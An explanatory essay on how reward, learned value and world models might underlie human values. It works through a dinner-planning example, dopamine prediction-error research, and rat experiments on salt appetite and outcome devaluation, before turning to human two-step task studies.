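# How human values relate to innate reward and a learned model of the world

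## Reward, value and world model: the terms and a worked example

In everyday speech, a person's values are the things they care about, such as food, warmth, their children, what a friend thinks of them, and sometimes how their country will fare after they are dead. Some accounts in neuroscience and AI research explain values through reward. In these accounts, valuing something means imagining a state of the world that contains it and expecting future reward from that state. Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an animal or a machine can use signals of good and bad outcomes to learn how to act.

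An account of this kind needs one part that turns states into reward and another that predicts which states will come about. For example, a person at her desk may look forward to cooking with a friend that evening, though nothing rewarding has happened yet. To do so, she needs a disposition to find warm food and company good, or she could foresee the evening without caring whether it happened. She also needs a model of the world that predicts the friend will turn up and the shop will be open. Without that model, she would still enjoy the dinner once it was in front of her, but she would have no reason to go shopping for it.

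She must have learned the predictions, since no genome contains a particular friend or a particular supermarket. It is harder to say where the disposition comes from. A machine learning to play a video game can receive points directly from the program, but an animal in nature receives no points. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this the reward paradox. The taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace reaches an animal through its senses like any other observation, so the animal itself has to assign value to it. A common answer is that evolution built circuits that automatically convert certain observations into reward. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for drives such as hunger and fatigue, but doubt that it covers everything people find rewarding.

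Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, has developed a version of the idea into a theory of how the brain produces human values. Other writers dispute whether people value reward itself or whether reward is only evidence of what they value.

### The terms

Reward is a signal of how good or bad things are now, and it drives learning. Innate reward comes from circuits the genome specifies, such as those for sweetness, pain or warmth. The reward function is the rule that determines how much reward each state produces, where a state is a situation the agent can be in.

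Value, in the technical sense, looks ahead. It is the sum of future reward that an agent can expect from a state or a plan, with later reward counting for less. Reward and value can come apart sharply. A diner on the last mouthful of an excellent meal, with the bill and a long wet walk still to come, has high reward and low value. (A person's values, in the plural and the everyday sense, are a different thing again, and whether the technical notion explains them is the question.) The literature is not strict about these words. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, use "reward" for the positive value that a creature ascribes to an object, an act or a bodily state, which runs the two notions together, but their mathematics keeps them apart:

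V = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the state t steps from now and r(sₜ) is the reward in that state. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward once for each step, so later rewards count for less. E is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. The reward function supplies r. A world model, meaning learned knowledge used to predict what will happen, including the effects of one's own actions, can supply the states and their probabilities. The discount factor is separate from both and reflects how much the agent minds waiting for reward.

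The critic is the learned part of an agent that estimates value. Unlike the reward function, it can be wrong. It may assign a high value to a plan that will bring little reward, and learning corrects such errors.

In human cases, we also need the term "self-model", which is the part of a person's world model that represents their own body, future, reputation and motives. Without a self-model, a person could predict that it will snow but fail to predict that she will be cold.

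### Dinner with a friend

Suppose that the evening has three steps, and that γ is 0.9. Shopping is a mild nuisance and brings a reward of −1. Cooking brings 0. Dinner with the friend brings 10. The alternative is to eat alone now, for an immediate reward of 6. (The figures are arbitrary, and only their relations matter.) The value of the plan to cook is

−1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 7.1

which beats 6, so she goes shopping. The margin is thin and depends on her patience. With γ at 0.8 the same plan comes to 5.4, and she eats alone although she expects exactly the same evening and would enjoy it exactly as much. It also depends on the odds. If there is one chance in five that the friend cancels and leaves her with a dinner worth only 4, the average dinner is worth 8.8 and the plan 6.13, still just ahead.

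Now the friend sends a message: he is ill. Dinner will be worth 4 for certain, and the value of the plan becomes

−1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 4 = 2.24

The value drops from 7.1 to 2.24 as soon as she has read the message and thought about it; she doesn't have to sit through a disappointing dinner first. She likes company as much as she did ten minutes ago, but a fact in her world model has changed, so the value has changed too. This is a computed value, which the agent works out at the moment of choice by imagining consequences.

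Brains and machines also have a cheaper way of doing things. An agent that has cooked with the friend on many evenings can store the number 7.1 and read it off the next time without imagining anything. That is a cached value. The usual method of learning such numbers is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s. After each step the agent calculates a prediction error:

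δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the stored value of the state the agent has just left, r is the reward it received there, and V(s′) is the stored value of the state that came next. If the reward plus the discounted value of the next state exceeds V(s), then V(s) was too low and δ is positive. The agent then moves V(s) a fraction of the way toward that sum, V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, where α is the learning rate. The agent can learn at each step without waiting for the final outcome, because it uses the estimate for each state to correct the estimate for the state before it.

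After many good evenings, the stored values settle at 10 for sitting down to dinner, 9 for starting to cook and 7.1 for setting out to the shop. Every prediction error is then zero. At the shop, for example, the error is −1 + 0.9 × 9 − 7.1 = 0.

The friend's illness leaves these stored numbers where they are. Suppose that the agent cooks anyway, has an evening worth 2.24 in total, and moves its cached value towards that figure with a learning rate of 0.1. The new value is

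7.1 + 0.1 × (2.24 − 7.1) = 6.61

and 6.61 still beats eating alone. An agent that chose by cached value would go on shopping for two more poor dinners before the number fell below 6. That is the generous version, too, because it lets the whole evening correct the starting value in one go. Under the one-step rule above, the first poor evening changes only the value of sitting down to dinner, from 10 to 9.4. The second reaches the value of starting to cook. The value of setting out to the shop does not move until the third, and then by about 0.005.

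Researchers call the cached kind of learning model-free and the computed kind model-based. *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (Krausz and colleagues, 2023) gives a spatial example. When an animal takes one path through a maze and finds food at the end, a model-free learner raises the value of that path, while a model-based learner can also raise the value of every other path that leads to the same place. Model-based learning takes more computation because imagining consequences means searching through many possible futures, and in practice the search has to stop somewhere. At that point a planner can fall back on a critic's estimate of everything further on. The dinner's 10 might already include a stored estimate of the good that tends to come from keeping up a friendship. So the two kinds of value mix, and people probably seldom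 judge that a plan is worth it by calculation alone.

### When she has just eaten

In this case the friend is well again, but the cook has had a large late lunch. The shop is open, the recipe works, and the friend will come, as before, but food would now bring the cook less reward. Say the reward from eating alone falls from 6 to 1, and the reward from dinner with the friend falls from 10 to 5 because the company is still good. The plan to cook is now worth −1 + 0.81 × 5 = 3.05, and eating alone is worth 1.

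Schultz and colleagues include this dependence in their description of reward. They write that a stimulus has no fixed value, and that animals value the same thing differently depending on their internal state when they encounter it. Cached values, however, don't change when the internal state does. An agent with a stored value of 6 for eating alone would have to eat on a full stomach and get a reward of 1 before it corrected the 6 to 5.5.

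If hunger counts as part of her state, her reward function is the same as before and only its input has changed; otherwise, the function itself has changed. For hunger, the choice is mostly a matter of definition. Juechems and Summerfield think it is more than that in other cases. They find it hard to treat a mood or a moral conviction as one more feature of the agent's environment, yet a hamburger may be worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian. The vegetarian's preference is especially hard to explain for any account that starts from innate reward, since nobody supposes that the genome specifies a circuit for vegetarianism.

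She also needs her self-model to value the plan, because at three o'clock she has to predict how hungry she will be at dinner at eight. How full she feels now is a poor substitute for that prediction. If she predicts that she will be hungry again by eight, the plan is worth 7.1, as before, and only eating now has lost its appeal.

### Dopamine and the prediction error

The activity of dopamine neurons in the brain resembles this formalism. Dopamine is a chemical messenger, and the neurons that release it sit mostly in the midbrain and send their fibres to regions involved in motivation and action. Schultz and colleagues drew on recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of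 training, the burst came at the light, and the juice produced no response. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment when the juice should have arrived, more than a second after the light.

The update rule yields all three results. Before training, every stored value is zero, so the juice produces a δ equal to its full reward. After training, the light comes without warning and raises the value from zero to a positive number, so δ is positive at the light. When the juice arrives, the stored expectation cancels its reward, and δ is zero. If the juice doesn't arrive, r is zero but the expectation is still subtracted, so δ is negative. The bursts also returned when the juice came half a second early or late.

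In the original finding, between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons behaved this way. Puffs of air to the hand or drops of saline in the mouth did not set off the same bursts, and few of the neurons responded to cues for unpleasant outcomes. The −1 for shopping therefore has no obvious counterpart in these data. The signal was also much the same for a morsel of apple as for juice. Schultz and colleagues point out that an agent that learned only from a single number of this sort might learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

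Later experiments have provided evidence that dopamine prediction errors cause learning, which recordings alone cannot show. If a light already predicts food for a rat, and an experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound because it already expects the food. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts how Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons in this kind of experiment and found that an artificial prediction error was enough to make the rats learn about the added cue. *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) discusses an experiment designed to test whether such stimulation acts as a prediction error or merely makes the reward seem better than it is. The results favoured the prediction error explanation.

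This evidence for the claim about human values is good but partial. The 1997 model has no world model. It learns stored values from experience, one step at a time, so its success mainly supports cached value. Other results suggest that the dopamine signal depends on more than the cache. Dudhabhate and Costa report that when experimenters make a particular food less desirable to an animal, dopamine responses to that food shrink immediately. Slow correction of stored values would not produce this immediate change. They also describe dopamine responses when one reward replaces another of similar size, and a role for dopamine in learning that involves no reward. If those findings hold up, dopamine may help to train the world model as well as the critic. Dudhabhate and Costa call the basic result one of the most replicated in neuroscience, but they expect the field either to improve the standard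 theory significantly or to abandon it.

### Ramps

The simple theory has the most trouble with rewards that an animal fully expects. In the dinner example, the stored values rise from 7.1 to 9 to 10 over the evening while the prediction error stays at zero. If dopamine signals prediction error, it should likewise stay flat as a well-trained animal approaches a familiar reward, even though value is rising. But in 2013 researchers found that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, rises steadily as animals approach a predictable reward.

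The ramp may be value itself, and serve to motivate the animal. Defenders of the prediction error reply that δ stays positive and grows if stored value rises more steeply near the goal than discounting alone would make it. Mikhael, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The role of state uncertainty in the dynamics of dopamine*, instead attribute the ramp to the animal's uncertainty about where it is, which they assume is greater for the state ahead than for the one just left. Anatomy may account for some of the disagreement. In a 2025 conference abstract, de Jong, Liang and Lammel report that dopamine neurons near the middle of the midbrain show ramps, while those further to the side signal the ramp's rate of change, which is closer to a prediction error.

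Whether ramps appear also depends on the design of the experiment. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) played mice an eight-second tone and gave them sugar water a second after it ended. The pause between trials averaged either 8 or 55 seconds, and the tone either stayed at one pitch or changed pitch steadily as the reward approached. Ramps appeared only when the pauses were short and the pitch changed, and they appeared on the first day the mice experienced that combination. In a virtual corridor, ramps also appeared only with short pauses. The group had predicted this from a rival theory, in which animals learn by looking back from a reward for its likely causes, and look back over a shorter period when events are more frequent.

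*Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control* (Priestley and Akam, 2026) gives the explanation of ramps that bears most directly on cached and computed value. It supposes that the brain has both, and that the computed value helps to train the cached one. In the update rule, the value of the next state, V(s′), mixes a computed estimate with the cached one, while the term subtracted from it, V(s), is cached alone. Early in training, the computed values are already roughly right and the cached ones are still near zero. The error at each step is therefore roughly proportional to the value of the next state, which rises as the animal nears the goal. If this is correct, a ramp is a sign that an animal's predictions about where it is heading are helping to train its cached values.

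The peer reviewers liked the idea but questioned it closely. One asked for a justification for letting the computed system learn fifty times faster than the cached one in most of the simulations. Another asked which results older versions of the theory could not already explain. The idea may also conflict with anatomy. Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, studied the circuit behind the subtraction in the update rule. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reported the result as support for the standard theory, which had been under scrutiny for some years. On one reviewer's reading of that circuit, the value that the brain subtracts is a delayed copy of the value it adds, so a computed estimate that entered only on the adding side would push the cached values too high.

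Tracking ramps over time should help decide between the explanations. If Priestley and Akam are right, ramps must fade in a stable environment, because the cached values eventually catch up. One study of animals running to a familiar goal found weaker ramps after long training. Floeder and colleagues found that ramps in response to tones were stable over eight days, but that may be too short for slowly learned values to catch up.

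## Rats whose bodily needs change: the salt and food devaluation experiments

The cook in the dinner example has eaten on a full stomach many times, so when she expects little from a second meal, she may be remembering those times. To test whether an animal can value something correctly without such a memory, an experimenter has to put it into a bodily state it has never experienced. Sodium deficiency is a good choice because laboratory feed contains plenty of salt. Wild animals often run short of it, but a laboratory rat can go its whole life without craving it.

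### The salt lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained twelve rats in a chamber where metal levers slid out of the walls. When one lever appeared, together with a sound such as a tone, the rat got a squirt of salt solution through a tube implanted in its mouth. The tube was needed because the solution was three times as salty as seawater, and rats will not usually drink anything that salty. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The squirts arrived whatever the rat did, so this was Pavlovian learning rather than instrumental learning, in which the animal's own action brings the outcome.

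The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall when it came out. After at least fifty pairings, the experimenters injected the rats one night with furosemide and deoxycorticosterone, two drugs that mimic sodium deficiency and cause a strong appetite for salt by the next day.

The next day the levers came out as before, but no liquid followed, so the rats had no chance to discover that salt now tasted good. They went up to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to where the salt lever would appear before it came out. The rats treated the sugar lever as they always had and kept ignoring the third lever, so the drugs had not just made them more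 active or more attracted to levers in general.

Later that day the experimenters started squirting the salt solution again. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws at tastes they enjoy, and gape at tastes that disgust them. The rats now showed signs of enjoying the salt forty times as often as on any earlier day, and signs of disgust had fallen by more than half. Tasting the salt did not make the lever any more attractive. Five days later, when their sodium was back in balance, the rats partly avoided the lever again, although they had not tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

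Robinson and Berridge also examined the brains of 21 other rats for Fos, a protein that builds up in neurons that have recently been active. The salt lever and the salt appetite together produced far more Fos in the nucleus accumbens than the appetite did alone, and Fos also rose in the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons. These figures are rough because the 21 rats were spread over four conditions. The paper's abstract lists the orbitofrontal cortex among the responding regions, but the rise there was not statistically significant.

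The main result also comes from a small group, twelve rats, but essentially all of them changed their behaviour, and older experiments support the result. Rats that run short of sodium for the first time will drink more of an almond or banana flavour that they previously tasted mixed with salt. Robinson and Berridge concede that training with the sugar lever may have helped the rats find a metal lever attractive. Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, suggests that the rats may have been slightly short of salt occasionally while growing up, and that their feed probably tasted slightly salty, so perhaps they had already learned that salt is good when they are short of it and only had to generalise. He thinks this is less likely than an innate explanation, but worth checking.

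### What a stored value would do

Suppose training has left a rat with a cached value of −5 for the salt lever. The number reflects how bad the squirts were, but not that they were salty. A mild electric shock might have left the same −5. So the number doesn't change when the rat's body runs low on sodium.

The cached value does change during the test, but slowly. No squirt follows the lever, so the rat gets a reward of 0 where it expected −5, and the prediction error is +5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the cached value rises to −4.5 after the lever's first appearance and −4.05 after the second. After ten appearances it is still about −1.7. It can rise towards zero but never pass it, so at best the rat would become indifferent to the lever.

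A world model alone does not solve the problem. A rat could predict that the lever leads to salt, but its only memories of that salt would be of disgust. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, compare planning to searching a tree of possible futures with a remembered value on each leaf, and no leaf in this rat's tree records salt as pleasant. A planner that tried to infer its own reward function from past rewards would do little better, because none of those rewards came while its body lacked sodium. It might reasonably become less sure about salt, but the rats went straight for the lever.

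The information that salt is good for an animal short of sodium must therefore come from something other than the rat's memories of salt, and the genome is the obvious candidate. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, for instance, models salt appetite by treating reward as the reduction of a bodily need. The rat learned from experience that this lever goes with salt. The explanations below differ over how the innate and learned information combine.

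### "Wanting" and "liking"

In the title of Robinson and Berridge's paper, "wanting" is a technical term for incentive salience, the power of a reward, or of a cue for it, to catch an animal's attention and draw it closer. It differs from "liking", the pleasure of getting the reward, which experimenters infer from the tongue movements and gapes. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (2016), Berridge and Terry Robinson (not Mike Robinson, who ran the salt experiment) argue that large, robust brain systems that include dopamine produce "wanting", while smaller, more fragile systems that do not need dopamine produce "liking". On their theory, addictive drugs can leave the "wanting" systems over-sensitive, so that addicts crave a drug they no longer much enjoy.

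*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment meant to separate "wanting" from pleasure and from the prediction of reward. Rats learned that one cue was followed by a second cue and then by sugar. The first cue is the earliest sign that sugar is coming, the second prompts the most eager approach, and the sugar itself gives the pleasure. The researchers then recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. A dose of amphetamine, or a course of it a month earlier, mainly increased the neurons' response to the second cue, as expected if the drug strengthens "wanting" without changing prediction or pleasure.

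"Liking" is close to what the first section called reward. "Wanting" resembles value, because it comes before the reward and moves the animal to act, but an agent that chose by value alone would never chase something it expected to be worthless. If Berridge and Robinson are right about addicts, "wanting" can increase without the person expecting more pleasure. Theories that equate valuing something with expecting reward from it would then fail to explain some human motivation. The salt experiment does not separate "wanting" from "liking", because both changed. More than 80 per cent of the rats made the facial movements of enjoyment at the lever before they had tasted any salt.

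### Rescaling the cue

*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the theory of "wanting" to two psychologists. In the 1970s Dalbir Bindra proposed that a cue for a reward takes on some of the reward's power to motivate. In the 1980s Frederick Toates added that the cue's power, like the pleasure of the reward, depends on the state of the body. Warmth is more pleasant to someone who is cold, and on Toates's view a sign of warmth should also be more attractive to them.

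Zhang and colleagues turned this into an equation. Learned values stay as they are, and a factor κ (kappa), which reflects the current state of the body, adjusts the pull of a cue at the moment when the animal meets it. If W is the pull, r the learned reward and V(s′) the stored value of what comes next, the adjustment takes one of two forms:

W = κr + γV(s′)  or  W = r + log κ + γV(s′)

When the body is in the same state as during training, κ is 1, log κ is 0, and both forms reduce to the ordinary cached value. An appetite raises κ above 1, and satiety lowers it below 1. Each appetite has its own κ, so a lack of salt makes cues for salt more attractive but has little effect on cues for sugar.

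Modeling the rats' response to the salt lever requires the second form, which adds log κ to the cue's value. In one of their simulations, training gives an unpleasant cue a value of about −1.3. Multiplying that by a κ of 5 would give −6.5, and the rat would flee faster. Adding log 5, which is about 1.6, gives 0.3, and the rat approaches. Multiplying by a negative number could also have flipped the sign, but it would reverse the order of related tastes. If three salt solutions were worth −1, −2 and −3, the nastiest would become the nicest. Adding the same amount to each keeps them in order.

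As evidence, Zhang and colleagues cite recordings from the ventral pallidum in an earlier version of the salt experiment that used tones instead of levers. Before the rats developed a salt appetite, neurons there fired strongly only to the tone for sugar. Afterwards, the neurons fired at least as strongly to the tone for salt, though the rats had not yet tasted salt while craving it. A tone has no location to approach, so the firing cannot have been a by-product of the rats walking toward something.

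The equation describes the size of the change but does less to explain it, because nothing in the equation determines how large κ should be. It could have fitted a weaker reversal equally well. Dayan and Berridge, one of whom helped write the equation, criticize it for not explaining how the brain arrives at the new value. For κ to change the value of the salt lever but not the others, the brain has to know that the salt lever is paired with salt, and an ordinary cached value does not contain that information.

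### Predicting the taste

Dayan and Berridge therefore propose that Pavlovian learning can use a world model. The lever leads the rat to expect saltiness, and the brain evaluates that sensation according to the body's current needs. The rat expects the same sensation before and after the injections, but its brain values that sensation differently.

The world model involved could be very simple. Pavlov thought that a cue comes to excite some of the brain areas that the outcome excites, and this might be enough to make a lever attractive in the way salt is. It would also help to explain why the rats nibbled a piece of metal that had never been salty, though they had not mistaken the metal for salt. Dayan and Berridge mention hungry rats that learned to expect food whenever another rat appeared. These rats approached and groomed the other rat rather than trying to eat it.

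After very long training, however, an animal may keep responding eagerly to a cue for food that has since become disgusting. The usual explanation is that the cue's value is cached, but Dayan and Berridge suggest that the animal's prediction may instead have become vague. An animal that once expected watermelon may now expect something juicy and pleasant, so a new disgust for watermelon would not make the cue less attractive. They admit that this makes cached and computed value harder to tell apart. One test is whether information learned elsewhere changes the cue's value. Someone who reads in the newspaper that street food in London is unhygienic may find the smell of cooking less tempting in London but not elsewhere, even if she cannot tell what is cooking. Reading the newspaper would not change a cached value.

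*Reward Bases*, a model from 2024, explains instant changes in value with a simpler mechanism. It stores a separate learned value for each type of reward, corrects each with its own prediction error, and weights them by the animal's present needs. For example, the salt lever might have a stored value of 5 for salt and 0 for every other reward. If the weight on salt is −1 in a healthy rat and +1 in one that lacks sodium, the lever's total value changes from −5 to 5 at once, without the rat having to imagine anything. The weights and a separate category for salt would have to be innate. A small set of stored values may therefore be enough to explain the salt experiment, although a single stored value is not.

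Either explanation fits the quick fall in dopamine responses when a food loses its appeal. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) found that dopamine responses to a food cue fell once rats had eaten their fill, with no further pairings of cue and food. Whether salt appetite itself depends on dopamine is less clear. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not change rats' appetite for salt. Rats might still need dopamine to be drawn to a salt cue, but the result poses a problem for theories that give dopamine the main role in "wanting".

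### Consulting the innate circuits

In textbook reinforcement learning, the reward function scores only what actually happens. The salt experiment suggests that a planner might also be able to use it to score hypothetical states. The rat would imagine tasting salt, its innate circuits would respond as they would to real salt in a body short of sodium, and that response would make the plan attractive. Byrnes wrote about the puzzle in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), which he has since marked as out of date. His 2024 post gives a more limited version of the idea.

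The limits arise because the innate circuits, which Byrnes places in the hypothalamus and brainstem, have no direct access to the learned world model. The genome could hardly wire them to respond to the thought of a lever, since no gene can specify which neurons will come to represent levers. On his account, learned predictors translate whatever the animal is thinking about into a few signals related to the body, such as an expectation of salt that might start the mouth watering. An innate circuit combines this signal with the body's sodium level and marks the thought as good or bad. The rats' predictors produced the same signal before and after the injections, but the circuit responded to it differently.

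This account agrees with Dayan and Berridge on the main point, that the brain predicts a sensation and evaluates it afresh. It adds that an animal's innate reward can evaluate only things that its predictors can put into bodily terms. Byrnes also thinks that these bodily predictions fade quickly if a delay or distraction comes before the outcome. The salt lever made the predictions easier to sustain, because it stayed out for eight seconds and the squirt came the instant it withdrew.

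### Food that makes a rat ill

Outcome devaluation is the standard test of whether an animal working for a reward knows what it is working for. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a classic version in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and occasionally received another kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then made the rats averse to one of the two foods by giving them an injection that made them ill after eating it. When the rats returned to the lever, pressing it produced no food, so they could learn nothing new from pressing. Rats that had become averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than rats that had become averse to the free food.

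Pressing the lever had never led directly to illness in either group, so a cached value for pressing would have been the same in both. The rats must have combined two facts they learned separately, that the lever gives the food and that the food makes them sick. After enough training, rats may stop combining them. Byrnes cites a 1982 study by Adams as an early demonstration that heavily trained rats keep pressing for food they no longer want, as they would if a cached value controlled their pressing.

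The task was easier than the salt experiment in one respect, though. The rats had eaten the food and then felt ill, so they did not have to work out its value without having experienced it as bad.

### Rats that have to taste it first

Bernard Balleine and Dickinson studied how animals behave when their bodily needs change but they have not yet tried the food in their new state. In the version that Byrnes recounts, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty and disconnected the lever and the chain. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, even though a thirsty rat ought to prefer the lever.

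Before the training, other rats had drunk the sugar water and eaten the pellets while thirsty, with no lever or chain in the cage. In the test, they pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning. The rats in the first group were thirsty and had learned that the lever gave sugar water, but they behaved as if they did not know how good sugar water is to a thirsty rat.

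One possible explanation is that the brain stores a value for each outcome as well as for each action. Suppose a hungry rat has learned to value both sugar water and pellets at 5. When it becomes thirsty, both values stay at 5, so it has no preference. If it then drinks sugar water while thirsty, it stores a new value of 8 for sugar water in that state, which raises the value of any action that leads to sugar water whenever it is thirsty. Innate reward determines the new value when the rat drinks, and the planner later uses the stored value without using innate reward again.

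The table compares this arrangement with the alternatives.

| How the brain holds value | Salt lever, in a new salt appetite | Lever for food that now causes illness | Lever for sugar water, after a switch from hunger to thirst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cached value for each lever | Still repels | Rat keeps pressing | No change |
| World model with a remembered value for each outcome | Still repels | Rat presses less | Changes once the rat has drunk while thirsty |
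| World model with innate reward applied to the predicted outcome | Attracts at once | Rat presses less | Changes at once |
| What the rats did | Attracted at once | Pressed less, unless heavily trained | Changed once they had drunk while thirsty |

No single row of predictions matches the last row, so the rats probably value things in more than one way. What determines which way they use is less clear. Robinson and Berridge think that an instant change requires a distinct Pavlovian cue, such as their lever, that the brain can make attractive. Byrnes puts more weight on time. A rat that presses for sugar water has to press, walk to the dispenser and open a flap before it can drink, and he thinks that is long enough for the bodily prediction to fade.

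An unplanned result from Balleine's first study supports him. Rats trained hungry but tested on full stomachs kept pressing the lever often but seldom opened the flap. Rats trained on full stomachs but tested hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Pressing depended on past experience, while opening the flap, one step from the food, depended on current hunger. The smell of food at the flap might explain this, but Balleine and Dickinson later studied the question more systematically and found that incentive learning mattered only slightly for almost immediate outcomes and more for distant ones.

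Rats with a new salt appetite will press a lever in a cage where they used to get salt water, which can look like an exception. Dickinson and a colleague tested this in 1983 with two groups of rats. For one group, the lever opened a door to salt water, and a door to plain water opened by itself from time to time. For the other group, the lever opened the plain-water door and the salt-water door opened by itself. When the researchers disconnected the lever and induced a salt appetite, both groups pressed equally often. The lack of salt made the rats press more, whether or not the lever had ever produced any. Byrnes suggests that the cage had become a cue for salt, which made the rats generally eager, and that the lever gave them something to do.

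The thirsty rats may instead have known the value of sugar water all along. In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain follows its cached or computed estimate of value, whichever it is more certain of. In a new bodily state, a rat might compute the right value but have little confidence in it, and so rely on the cached value until it tastes the sugar water. On this account, incentive learning makes the rat more confident in a value it could already compute. Dayan and Berridge consider the question open, but they point out that drugs that block dopamine receptors suppress the motivating effect of Pavlovian cues and leave incentive learning intact. The two therefore probably don't rely on exactly the same mechanism.

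Dickinson noticed the effect in himself. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit on the stalls, and he gagged when he tasted it. His stored value for watermelon was out of date, but he couldn't tell until he saw the fruit again.

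Most of what people care about is further away than fruit on a stall. Byrnes imagines someone spell-checking a cover letter because the person they are in love with will not date them until they get a job. The dull task appeals to them because of the imagined romance, but it does not make them blush. If human brains work like those of the rats, learned values mainly determine how much a distant aim is worth. Innate reward shaped those values in the past, but nothing necessarily checks them now. In a note added in January 2026, Byrnes concedes that he had oversimplified and that some bodily predictions in humans extend to more distant things. For example, after gagging on the watermelon, Dickinson would presumably have felt queasy just thinking about it.

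### The two-step task

Researchers have also looked for a mixture of cached and computed value in people, often with a task that Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. As *Active inference and the two-step task* describes it, a participant first chooses between two options, such as left and right. Left leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and right has the opposite odds. On either screen, the participant chooses between two further options and gets either a reward or nothing. The chances of reward drift slowly, so the participant has to keep learning.

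The trials on which the unlikely screen appears can show whether people plan. Suppose someone chooses left, gets the unlikely blue screen and wins. A learner who simply repeats winning choices will choose left again, but one with a correct model of the task will switch to right, because right usually leads to the blue screen. Nobody's bodily needs change during the game, so it can't show whether people get the reward's value from memory or from innate reward.

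In the original study and many later ones, people seemed to use both cached and computed value. *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* lists about twenty studies in which a mixture of the two explained the choices better than either alone. For a time, this was some of the most widely cited evidence that human choice draws on both.

Feher da Silva and Hare dispute this in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020). They suspected that many participants had been planning, but with a mistaken model of the task. When unlikely transitions happen for no apparent reason, people may invent one. For example, someone might believe that the first choice affects the chance of winning as well as which screen appears. That person would tend to repeat the first choice after any win, which would be taken as a sign of cached value in the usual analysis.

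To test the idea, Feher da Silva and Hare put the task into a story that explained the unlikely transitions. Their 2018 conference poster describes two versions, one with magic carpets (21 players) and one with spaceships (24 players). With the fuller instructions, people mainly planned their choices and showed little or no sign of relying on simple cached values. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they add that simulations and a reanalysis of older data show how easily the usual analysis can mistake a planner with a wrong model for someone who mixes planning with cached values.

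The task can also mislead in the other direction, by making cached strategies look like planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, used simulations to show that this can happen under some conditions. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) warns that changing the task's structure changes the results expected from each strategy, so a pattern that indicates planning in one version may not indicate it in another.

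The case for cached value in rats does not depend on any of this, because it rests partly on experiments in which heavily trained rats keep working for food they no longer want. The human evidence from the two-step task now looks much weaker. *Explicit knowledge of task structure is the primary determinant of human model-based action* (Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues, 2020) also concludes that whether people plan depends mainly on whether they know how the task works.

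Understanding a task may not be enough to make people plan, however. In *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2020) tracked people's computer mouse movements and found signs that they understood the structure of a task even when they did not use it to choose. Their paper came out before Feher da Silva and Hare's, but it suggests that clear instructions do not fully explain whether people plan. People may leave an accurate model unused if planning earns them little. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) report in *When models matter* that people learn to adjust how much they plan to the demands of the environment.

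## How people value outcomes they have only imagined

The rats in the salt experiment had tasted the salt before they came to want it, but people often have to value things they have never experienced, such as a job in another city or a dish on a foreign menu. They have no cached value for such an outcome, so they have to imagine it by combining things they already know, and then find it appealing or not.

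### Tea jelly

Helen Barron, Raymond Dolan and Timothy Behrens looked for this process in 2013 using thirteen unusual combinations of familiar foods, such as tea jelly and beetroot custard. Nineteen people could see the new foods but not taste or smell them. They chose between pairs of these foods during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen as a rough sign of neural activity. Afterwards they bid for the foods in an auction designed to reveal how much each was worth to them. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the middle of the forehead, rose with the value of the chosen food.

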